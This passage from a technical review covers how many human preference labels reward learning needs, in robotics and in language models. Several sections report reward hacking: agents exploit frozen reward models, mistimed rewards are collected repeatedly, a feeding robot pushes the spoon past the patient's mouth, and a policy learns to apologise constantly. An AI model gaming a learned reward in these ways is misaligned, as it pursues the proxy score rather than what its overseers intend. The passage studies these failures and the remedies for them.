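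SDP also has some of the better evidence from people who didn't design the method. Sixteen participants, some with no computing background, used 40 comparisons to train an agent to swing up a pendulum or 48 to train one to swing up a pole on a cart. In both tasks, SDP significantly beat PEBBLE on learning speed or final performance. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning papers from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half tested their methods on people other than the authors.

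#### Letting the reward model label its own pairs

In SURF, the reward model labels extra pairs of clips itself when it is confident of the answer. It then trains on these pseudo-labels along with the human labels, and on shortened versions of the clips. Two comparisons with PEBBLE gave opposite results. In the experiments by Metcalf and colleagues, SURF had a higher average score than PEBBLE (0.55 against 0.46), and its advantage was clearest with 50 labels. In the other comparison, on Cheetah-run with 500 labels, SURF did much worse (0.56 against 0.86).

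*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues) reports average scores of 0.43 for SURF and 0.53 for PEBBLE on six tasks, relative to an agent trained on the true reward. SURF's pseudo-labels come from the reward model's own predictions, so they can reinforce a wrong prediction as easily as a right one. In a sparse-reward task such as opening a door, a reward model trained without any examples of an open door can be confident only about how it ranks failures.

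Bai and colleagues go in nearly the opposite direction and try to prevent overconfidence. The usual loss keeps falling as the reward model widens the gap between the preferred clip and the other one, so with 100 answers the network can become extremely sure of each. Their method treats every answer as slightly uncertain. If ε is the assumed chance that an answer is wrong, the best gap in total reward is

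$$\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

With ε at 0.1, the gap is 2.2, and widening it further has no benefit. STAR also estimates the value of actions from steps the agent has taken, and discourages the policy from relying on high estimates for actions it hasn't tried. With 100 comparisons each for Button Press and Window Open and 4,000 for Sweep Into, STAR's average score matched that of an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE averaged 0.36 with the same numbers of comparisons. The original PEBBLE experiments used at least 2,500 comparisons for each of the first two tasks, though clip length may explain part of the difference.

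Bai and colleagues also tested STAR with human labels on a sparse-reward task. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal, and the task's own reward is zero until it arrives. The agents learned from recorded trajectories and existing human comparisons instead of exploring. STAR scored 58.7 on average over four sets of recordings from two mazes, compared with 58.8 for a standard algorithm trained on the true reward and 20.2 for an ordinary learned reward. Because the agents did not have to explore, this result is not evidence that STAR would help an untrained agent find the goal.

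#### Learning a list of features first

The theorems on label counts assume a short list of useful features. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, learn such a list from recorded behaviour before anyone gives a label. Their network learns which states the agent is likely to visit later from each starting point. It represents each state s by a vector b(s), typically with at most a few hundred components, and each task by a vector z of the same length. The network also learns a policy for each possible z, so the choice of z determines the agent's behaviour.

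People's comparisons then only have to identify z. If b_A and b_B are the average feature vectors of two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip A becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z\cdot(b_A-b_B)}}$$

With the features fixed, the loss has no false minima where the search for z could get stuck. The full method also adjusts the features to the new task. This removes that guarantee, but it raised the average score from 663 to 847 on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. The best competing preference method scored 631.

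When Yang and colleagues cut the number of scripted comparisons on these tasks from 2,000 to 200, performance fell by only about 10%. The 2,000 pairs came from 400 clips, so each clip appeared in ten pairs on average. A person labelling them would therefore have had much less footage to watch than if every pair had used new clips.

They also used human comparisons for two manipulation tasks with sparse success signals. In Adroit Pen, a simulated hand has to turn a pen. On one set of recordings, their method scored 89.0, against 75.1 for a method that learns from preferences without a reward model. On another set, their method scored lower, at 70.2 against 76.3. On a button-pressing task, their method succeeded 71.2% of the time and a method based on ranked lists 70.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

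Learning features in advance can reduce the number of labels a person has to give, but the features, like the labels, depend on experience of the goal. In an experiment where a point moves to one of four corners, the method scored 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score partly to the recordings the method learned from, which rarely included the bottom right corner.

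### Asking a vision-language model first

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, label most pairs of clips using a model trained on images and captions to match pictures with sentences. Their method, ROVED, turns an instruction such as "open the door" and each image in a clip into vectors, then measures how closely each image's vector points in the same direction as the instruction's. It labels the clip with the higher total similarity as preferred.

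These judgements are often wrong, so ROVED checks them against the current reward model. It measures the disagreement between the two models as −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the vision-language model's choice. ROVED accepts the label when the disagreement is low, such as 0.11 for P = 0.9. Above 6.9 (P below 0.001), it treats the label as wrong and reverses it. Pairs between the acceptance threshold and 6.9 are uncertain, and the teacher labels some of them. The teacher provides 250 labels at the start. Each round after that samples 128 pairs and sends at most 32 of them to the teacher.

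The teacher's answers also help correct the vision-language model. A small added network adjusts the model's vectors to fit these answers, and learns to infer from two successive images which action the robot took. Without training on this second task, performance rose at first but later fell as the robot's behaviour changed.

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight Meta-world tasks. On most of them, it matched PEBBLE with half as many teacher labels. It needed 63.5% fewer labels on Button Press, 66.6% fewer on Sweep Into and 80% fewer on Drawer Open. ROVED did reasonably well when it chose the teacher's pairs at random, but better when it chose uncertain ones. This is clearer evidence for asking about uncertain pairs than the earlier experiments provide, perhaps because the vision-language model can label the easy ones.

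A corrected model also reduces the number of labels needed for related tasks. ROVED needed fewer labels to learn to open a drawer after learning to open a door, and fewer to learn to open a window after learning to close one. This raised the total saving to between 75% and 90%. In the best case, 2,500 teacher labels were as effective as 25,000. A person making 750 comparisons an hour would still need more than three hours to make 2,500.

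#### Fewer labels or fewer human labels?

ROVED reduces the number of labels the teacher gives, but not the number the reward model receives. The reward model trains on 30,000 preferences, most of which come from the vision-language model. ROVED doesn't report any human participants in its experiments. A person who gets only the uncertain pairs may well answer more slowly or make more mistakes than average, as Hejna and Sadigh's users found with hard questions.

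The teacher can also be a larger vision-language model, which removes the need for human labels. Ghosh and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to compare single images. ROVED matched an earlier method with 10,000 of Gemini's answers instead of 20,000. Each answer took about five seconds, no faster than the contractors who compared Atari clips, but a model can run overnight. The main drawback is then the model's errors. A newer model would probably make fewer, but the experiment doesn't show how many fewer.

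#### Can such models recognise success in precise tasks?

When Ghosh and colleagues used either of two lightweight vision-language models from ROVED without a teacher, the robot made no meaningful progress. The models' similarity scores tended to rise towards the end of a successful attempt, but they were too coarse for manipulation. Detectors trained specifically on robot videos do better but still sometimes confuse a near miss with a success. For example, a misaligned plug can look almost the same as an inserted one and get almost the same similarity score for "insert the plug".

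One could instead ask the vision-language model only about pairs it can judge, such as an arm beside the door and an arm at the far end of the table. This would help most at the start of a sparse task, when the agent needs to learn to approach the handle and people who judge only the outcome would report a tie. It would help less at the end, when the reward model has to rank an open door above an unlatched one. Human labels are probably most useful there, provided the person can see the difference.

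### Comparing the savings

The table shows how many labels each method saved and who gave the labels. Where a paper compared methods at equal budgets, there is no saving to report.

| Method | Source of the missing information | Label budgets compared | Reported gain | Who gave the labels | Reward behind the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRank, Hwang and colleagues | Earlier answers | Equal, 200 to 40,000 | 29% more reward; 25% higher success rate | Script; 35 people on one running task | Dense |
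| Hejna and Sadigh | Ten earlier tasks | 200 to 2,500 against 4,000 to 50,000 | 20-fold saving | Script; four people on small budgets | Dense |
| REED, Metcalf and colleagues | Unlabelled experience | 50 against 500 | About tenfold on locomotion, less on manipulation | Script | Dense |
| SDP, Muslimani and Taylor | Random behaviour | Equal | Better in 23 of 36 tests | Script; 16 people on two swing-up tasks | Dense |
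| STAR, Bai and colleagues | Limits on overconfidence | Equal, 100 to 4,000 | 35% higher score than the best rival | Script; people for recorded data | Dense; sparse in AntMaze |
| Learned features, Yang and colleagues | Recorded behaviour | 200 against 2,000 | Tenfold saving for about 10% lower performance | Script; people on two manipulation tasks | Dense; people judged the sparse tasks |
| ROVED, Ghosh and colleagues | Vision-language model | Up to 25,000 for PEBBLE | 50 to 80% fewer teacher labels; up to 90% with transfer | No people reported | Not specified |

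The methods that save the most labels use outside knowledge of the task or the robot. Their label budgets also leave out the most work, whether 1.5 million scripted labels, a large set of recordings or the training of a vision-language model. None of the seven shows that an untrained agent can solve a sparse task with fewer labels from people who judge only the outcome.

### Can the savings be multiplied?

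Nobody has tested combining earlier tasks, unlabelled experience and a vision-language model. If their separate reductions of 20-fold, tenfold and fivefold multiplied, the number of labels would fall a thousandfold, from 50,000 comparisons to 50 on Sweep Into. The actual reduction is likely to be much smaller. A reward model trained on ten tasks with the same arm already captures much of how the arm moves, so REED would add less. Earlier tasks and a vision-language model may also provide the same information about what an open drawer looks like.

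Smaller combinations of methods do work. SDP improved methods that already used exploration bonuses or pseudo-labels, though not in every test. SeqRank's main results came from adding it to Meta-Reward-Net. Adding transfer from a related task to ROVED raised the label saving from 2–5 times to 4–10 times, which roughly halved the number of labels still needed. However, Hejna and Sadigh left out PEBBLE's exploration phase because it made little difference on the robot-arm tasks.

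There is also a minimum number of labels, because the agent has to learn from people's answers which goal they want, however much it already knows. Picking one goal out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes log₂ 1,000, or about ten, bits of information. That requires at least ten either-or questions, even if every question is perfectly chosen and every answer is correct.

Savings are more likely to multiply if they act on different parts of the problem. When people judge only the outcome, the number of comparisons is roughly

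$$\frac{n}{2p(1-p)}$$

where n is the number of informative comparisons that the reward model needs and p is the success rate. Better features or earlier tasks mainly lower n, while demonstrations mainly raise p. The table shows both effects for n = 100 and n = 10.

| Informative comparisons needed | Success rate 0.1% | Success rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 | 556 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 56 |

Demonstrations that raise the success rate from 0.1% to 10% reduce the number of labels by a factor of 90 here, and a tenfold more efficient reward model reduces it by another factor of ten. The second factor comes from experiments with dense rewards, in which nearly every comparison ranked one clip above the other. It may be smaller when the ten informative comparisons include only a few distinct successes.

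## Why can training fail even with many labels?

Training can fail even with many labels because more labels of the same kind don't fix two problems. First, a label budget counts all labels equally, but a person's label may not be as good as a scripted teacher's. People miss some differences that a script measures exactly and notice others that it doesn't measure. Second, even a correct label is only a guide to behaviour like that in the clips, and the agent soon does things that nobody has judged.

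### Where people and scripted teachers differ

In the 2017 experiments, human labels were usually somewhat less useful than scripted ones. In Atari, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer scripted ones, so 5,500 human labels were about as useful as 3,300 scripted ones. They suspected the gap came from careless mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and irregular working hours that concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. Human labels did better than scripted ones on the four-legged robot, where the annotators' preference for an upright robot was more useful than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright.

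Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made a more careful comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using 1,000 labelled pairs per task. The labels were added in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000 of 500,000. Fifty people judged every pair, and the majority answer became the label. The table shows the agents' returns as a share of the return of an agent trained on the true reward. The first two rows come from a separate test, in which agents trained for 20,000 steps after a single round of labels on identical pairs.

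| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After one round | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In the first round, the majority human label matched the script's on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running, yet agents trained on the human labels performed better. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people reported ties, while the script always picked one option. That fits the result in B-Pref, where a teacher that reported ties outperformed one that never did.

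Agents trained on the human labels fell behind only after labelling stopped. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people can't guide an agent as well once its behaviour is close to the target. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because a majority vote among 50 annotators removes almost all random mistakes, and the annotators agreed with each other more in the last round than in the first. Training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement was worse than training on 100 random pairs for standing and walking, and about equal for running.

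The comparison favours the script in one respect, because Metcalf and colleagues scored all the agents on the hand-written reward that the script used. Each of the 1,000 human labels in a run also used answers from 50 people, which is unusually many, so a single annotator would probably do worse.

#### The differences people can't see

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) gives an example of why fine distinctions can matter. A simulated robot arm could already open a drawer, using a policy trained to imitate ten scripted demonstrations. To improve on this policy, a planner generated 256 variations of its next 20 actions at every step, scored them with a learned reward and acted on the highest-scoring ones. When the planner used the true reward instead, it outperformed the original policy.

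One of the researchers then labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true scores. He called 55 pairs ties, and on the rest he agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time. With a reward model trained on these labels, the planner never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

The 55 ties seem to be why training failed. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by the true reward, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out the 55 tied pairs and ranked the rest correctly, it never opened. Leaving out 55 random pairs did not have this effect. The planner depended on the order of the tied pairs, which were too close for the person to rank.

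Labels that miss a small difference don't always harm training. Ibarz and colleagues found that people's labels in Qbert didn't distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip. Over 1,000 steps, the learned reward still matched the score well, because an agent that covers more tiles also produces more clips in which people can see it covering them.

#### Mistakes and mixed opinions

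Ibarz and colleagues measured an error rate of 5 to 10% in their annotators, then tested its effect by making a scripted teacher err at various rates. Errors at the annotators' rate did little harm in most games but severely hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. We would expect this from the earlier arithmetic, since false preferences can outnumber true ones when successes are rare.

Several annotators may also want different things. The 2026 paper *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* suggests that one set of crowd-sourced labels may mix several distinct preferences, which its algorithms, designed for one annotator, struggle to capture. If half the annotators want a fast robot and half want a careful one, a single reward model will learn a compromise that neither group wants, however many of them answer.

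### When rewarding progress backfires

In the chain of six steps, judging progress instead of the outcome cut the number of queries from 20,500 to 160. Real annotators achieved something similar in Enduro by rewarding progress towards passing other cars. Ibarz and colleagues also found human labels better than scripted ones in Beamrider, probably because the annotators rewarded progress there too. But human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because the annotators' idea of progress misled the agent.

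The chain example assumes that people compare whole runs from the same starting point and prefer the one that got further. Atari annotators saw 1.7-second clips that could begin anywhere, and were told to judge only what happened in the clip. They preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring, which created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same useless behaviour.

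Suppose a key lies ten steps to the right in a corridor, and people prefer clips in which the agent moves right. A reward model might learn to give 1 point for each step right and nothing for a step left. Walking straight to the key would then earn 10 points plus whatever the key is worth, while pacing back and forth for 1,000 steps would earn 500. If the model also deducted a point for each step left, pacing would earn nothing.

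In Enduro, the instructions told annotators to reward passing cars and to penalise being passed, so if an agent dropped back to overtake the same car again, the penalty would cancel the reward. In Pong and Breakout, annotators prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

#### Penalising death

Annotators in Montezuma's Revenge also penalised the agent for dying, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. Suppose a successful jump over the skull is worth r points, a death costs d points and standing still is worth nothing. If the agent survives the jump with probability p, attempting it pays only when

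$$pr - (1-p)d > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

If the reward for a successful jump equals the penalty for dying, the agent should avoid jumping until it survives more than half the time, but it can't get that good without practice. Without the penalty, any chance of success makes the jump worth trying. A learned reward can make the problem worse because people see many deaths and few successful jumps, so the model may learn the penalty long before it learns the reward for success.

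#### What people are judging

Scripted teachers usually compare clips by adding up the rewards in each, but people may not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that human preferences depend more on regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. On this view, people can rank two failed attempts to open a door because moving towards the handle wastes less time than waving at the air.

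However, the usual formula treats the preference as a difference in summed reward, so it may attach a permanent reward to reaching for the handle. An agent can then collect that reward repeatedly without opening the door. The paper avoids this problem by comparing whole trajectories, but says this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve credit. A practical compromise is to show annotators where each attempt ended and ask which is closer to the goal, instead of which clip contains more promising movement.

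### Labels from an earlier agent

Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong agent using only labels collected at the start of training. It sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, even though it had 5,000 labels, almost as many as the 5,500 in the usual procedure. An untrained player wins very few points, so the early clips probably showed little about how to win one.

Even labels collected throughout training can be out of date for a new agent. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run in each of nine games and trained new agents on it. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they exploited the reward model.

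Agents can exploit badly timed rewards. A comparison constrains only a clip's total reward, so a reward model can reward the agent a second before it picks up a key and still rank every clip correctly. An agent that steps back and forth at that point may collect the reward many times without taking the key. Ibarz and colleagues mention badly timed rewards as a reason some games are easier to exploit. The original run's labels would have corrected the loopholes its own agent found, but a new agent may find different ones.

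They found no lasting reward hacking when people or scripts kept labelling during training. The score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. Once an exploit became common, clips of it appeared in the comparisons, and the reward model learned to give it a low reward.

### Why an accurate reward model can fail

The three frozen models that agents exploited came from games that are hard to explore, but the same failure also occurs with far more labels and a dense reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained reward models on 52,326 scripted comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained agents on the frozen models.

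| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The agents had learned the behaviour that the models rewarded. On the reaching task, the arm had learned to fold up and spin. The learned reward gave this failed policy a score of 45 and the successful one a score of 3.

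The feeding task shows most clearly what went wrong. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the patient's mouth, with x negative when the spoon is behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for the distance |x|. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, where |x| and x are equal. A reward of −x therefore ranks those trajectories just as well as −|x| does. But −x keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. More comparisons of spoons in front of the mouth can't reveal this mistake, because both formulas give the same rankings there.

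The labels were also less varied than their number suggests. The 52,326 comparisons probably came from only 324 trajectories, because 324 trajectories form exactly that many pairs. Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to behaviour throughout, and was sometimes higher when behaviour was worse.

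#### A bound on the damage

Bakshi and Bose derive how much an error in the reward model can cost. Consider the range of behaviour an agent starts with, and suppose the planner or the training process shifts it towards behaviour with a higher predicted reward. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{predicted gain} - \sigma s$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the original behaviour, and s measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the original. If the original behaviour chooses equally among N options and the new behaviour chooses equally among the best k of them, s is √(N/k − 1).

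Suppose the predicted scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest predicted score should be about 2.8 above average. Choosing that plan gives s ≈ 16, so the guaranteed gain is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2. Choosing at random from the top-scoring quarter has a smaller predicted gain of 1.27, but s is only 1.73, so the guaranteed gain is +0.4. Both guarantees assume the worst case, in which the model overrates exactly the plans that the agent chooses. A search for high scores tends to find overrated plans.

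The bound allows small errors in a reward model to become large on sparse tasks, because the agent can't solve the task without moving far from the early behaviour the model was trained on. An agent that goes from succeeding once in 1,000 runs to succeeding every time has an s of at least √999, or about 32.

Held-out accuracy doesn't measure σ for the options the agent chooses between. In the drawer task, a reward model trained on 500 scripted labels was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but across the planner's 256 options, its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns.

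Bakshi and Bose also show that, for rewards linear in known features, the number of labels needed to guarantee a gain grows in proportion to the ratio of the variance among the agent's options to the variance among the labelled pairs. If the options have 100 times the variance in some feature, the bound requires 100 times as many labels. If the door is shut in every labelled clip, the pairs don't vary in whether it is open, so no number of them is enough.

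### Why labelling starts fast and slows down

Ibarz and colleagues' full schedule begins with 500 comparisons. After T steps of training, the labelling rate is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5\text{ million}}{T + 5\text{ million}}$$

Integrating this rate gives the approximate number of labels at each stage.

| Training steps | Labels | Labels per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | |
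| 0 to 5 million | 1,820 | 36 |
| 5 to 15 million | 1,820 | 18 |
| 15 to 35 million | 1,820 | 9 |
| 35 to 50 million | 840 | 6 |

The agent needs a reasonable reward model from the start, or it may settle into a bad policy that is hard to undo. Its behaviour also tends to change quickly at first and more slowly later. Christiano and colleagues used the same formula in Atari but trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels on new behaviour had enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, they were no longer training it on the oldest 2,500.

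One reason to save some labels for later in training is that an exploit is rare before the agent learns it. Suppose one early clip in 100,000 shows behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A person would have to watch about 300,000 clips, or 150,000 comparisons, to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. At 750 comparisons an hour, that takes 200 hours. Once training has made the behaviour appear in half the clips, half of random comparisons pair it with something else, so five comparisons give a 97% chance of at least one such pair.

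If every new clip shows the exploit, comparing new clips with each other is useless. People then have to compare them with older clips or demonstrations, or catch the exploit before it appears in every new clip. Catching it early requires frequent labelling, and people label less often than scripts. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, the scripted teacher answered after every 100,000 steps, while people labelled clips about every six hours, during which the agent trained for around 1.2 million steps.

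Holding labels back also matters when the agent is making ordinary progress. In the chain of six steps, only the first 27 of the 160 queries concern a step that the untrained agent is ready to learn, so the other 133 have to wait until it has learned earlier steps. The right share to hold back depends on how many times the agent's behaviour will change in ways that people need to judge, which nobody knows in advance. Christiano and colleagues used 25% of their labels on untrained behaviour in the robotics tasks and 9% in Atari, and Ibarz and colleagues used 7% at the start.

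### How well the remedies work

#### Regularisation

The usual regularisation limits how closely the reward model fits its labels. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Ibarz and colleagues added noise to the images and penalised large predicted rewards. These methods help with small datasets, but the held-out labels come from the same behaviour as the training labels, so a mistake like the one in the feeding task won't trigger a change in the weight penalty.

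Chakraborty, Bhaskar and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, propose a different kind of regularisation. They choose the reward model that maximises

$$\text{fit to the labels} + \lambda\, E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where the second term is the predicted return of the current policy π, and λ sets its weight. The idea is that a new reward model shouldn't suddenly make the agent's current behaviour look bad. On the two-legged Walker, the method reached a return of about 900 out of a possible 1,000, compared with about 500 for PEBBLE. Chakraborty and colleagues claim up to 70% better sample efficiency, but they don't express it as a number of labels saved.

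The experiments used only one kind of robot, with scripted teachers and a dense reward, and the results were sensitive to λ. They also measured returns but not whether reward hacking had become rarer. In a sparse task, the extra term could do harm because it raises the reward for failing while the agent fails. SDP does the opposite by giving random behaviour the lowest reward.

#### Ensembles and limits on search

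An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same labels. A cautious agent can use their average prediction minus the standard deviation, which penalises behaviour on which the models disagree. RUNE instead adds the standard deviation as a bonus to encourage exploration. An agent looking for a rare goal needs the bonus while people are still labelling, and the penalty makes more sense after they stop.

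Bakshi and Bose tested several remedies on the drawer task and a plate-sliding task. The table shows average true returns, with the number of successful runs in brackets where they report it.

| Method | Drawer, 500 scripted labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no planner | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Planner with the learned reward | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
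| Cautious ensemble of five | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Search limited by a 100-pair test | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |
| Half the labels on the planner's own behaviour | 834 (8/10) | | |
| Half the labels on the planner's own behaviour, cautious ensemble | 975 (10/10) | | |
| Planner with 2,000 scripted labels | 948 | | 319 |

The ensemble helped a lot with scripted labels on the drawer task but barely helped with human ones. Its members learn from the same labels and share many of the same mistakes, so their disagreement underestimated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. Quadrupling the number of labels solved the problem on the drawer task but didn't help on the plate task.

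The 100-pair test estimates how well the reward model ranks the planner's own options, then restricts the search accordingly. It prevented every failure in the table, but mostly by limiting how much the planner searched. With the human-labelled reward model, the planner stopped searching, so the learned reward contributed nothing. The tasks were simulated, with few runs per method, and a planner differs from a policy trained over millions of steps, though both favour behaviour that the reward model rates highly.

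#### Continued labelling

The timing of the labels mattered most. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 labelled pairs, ran the planner with it, and used the other 250 labels on the planner's behaviour. The average return rose from 504 to 834 with the same total number of labels. When they also used the cautious ensemble, 500 labels did about as well on this task as 2,000 collected in advance.

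When new labels aren't available, training can make better use of the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains a language model's reward model, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This significantly improved summaries and chatbot answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead updates the reward model using the policy's internal state, after a policy learned to apologise constantly because its reward model gave apologies higher scores. Reweighting can emphasise rare successes only if the old data contain them.

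Some of the later labels should come from someone new. When the researcher who had labelled the drawer clips also ranked the 100 test pairs, the test overstated how reliable his reward model was, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10.

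## How many labels do reward models for language models need?

For language models, people judge text instead of clips. They read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. The language model is the policy, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the answer. The reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model with an extra layer that outputs a score, so both models have already learned a lot about language before any labelling. The reward model then learns from comparisons through the same preference formula as in robotics.

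Most published label counts come from comparisons of summaries or chatbot answers. One of two summaries is nearly always a little better, so almost every comparison is informative. But the reward is sparse when a mathematics problem has one correct final answer or an agent has to complete a task on a computer. The success rate then matters as much as it does for a robot arm that has to open a door.

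### What doubling the data achieves

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 human comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models of different sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 of these. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1%, so the eightfold increase raised it by only about 3%. Doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. There was little room for more improvement, because two researchers chose the same summary only 73% of the time.

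*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fits a formula to the accuracy of reward models trained on comparisons of how helpful an assistant's answers are:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \ln\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \ln\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds one percentage point of accuracy, almost the same as for the Reddit summaries. The formula doesn't hold everywhere, though. On the summarisation data, accuracy changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion.

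Summaries take longer to compare than video clips because labellers have to read them. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of hours to label, which implies at most about 32 comparisons an hour, compared with 750 for Atari clips. Their policy also had a long head start, because it had first learned to imitate about 117,000 summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts.

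### How far a policy can push a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also optimized policies more and more strongly for an early reward model's score, then asked people to judge the summaries. Quality rose at first and then fell. Eventually, people liked summaries less when the reward model scored them higher.

Mapping this curve in detail would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model's score and tracked its gold score.

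They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy still behaves as it did at the start and grows as its answers become less typical of the original policy. The simplest way to optimise is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. The divergence is then

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

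$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where the second formula applies to reinforcement learning. The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the score falls to 1.16, even though the predicted reward is higher. If better data halved β, the peak would double to 2.5 and occur when d is 5.

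#### The 2,000-comparison threshold

More data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. They did find a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't help at all, whereas four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so the models needed more data rather than more training.

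The threshold comes from one set-up with GPT-3 models and error-free labels. Gao and colleagues found that larger models don't cross it much earlier, but they mention that other internal results contradicted this. The threshold isn't a minimum for reward models in general, since Christiano and colleagues' robots learned from 700 human comparisons. However, the quality of an answer to an arbitrary question depends on far more than the handful of distances and speeds that determined the robots' rewards.

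The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests why fresh labels help. If people label new answers and the reward model is retrained on them in each of k rounds, the predicted gold score rises by βd ln k. With β = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds would add 1.4. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, but the paper didn't test either assumption over several rounds.

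Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### A law of slow returns

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

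$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward across answers, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt.

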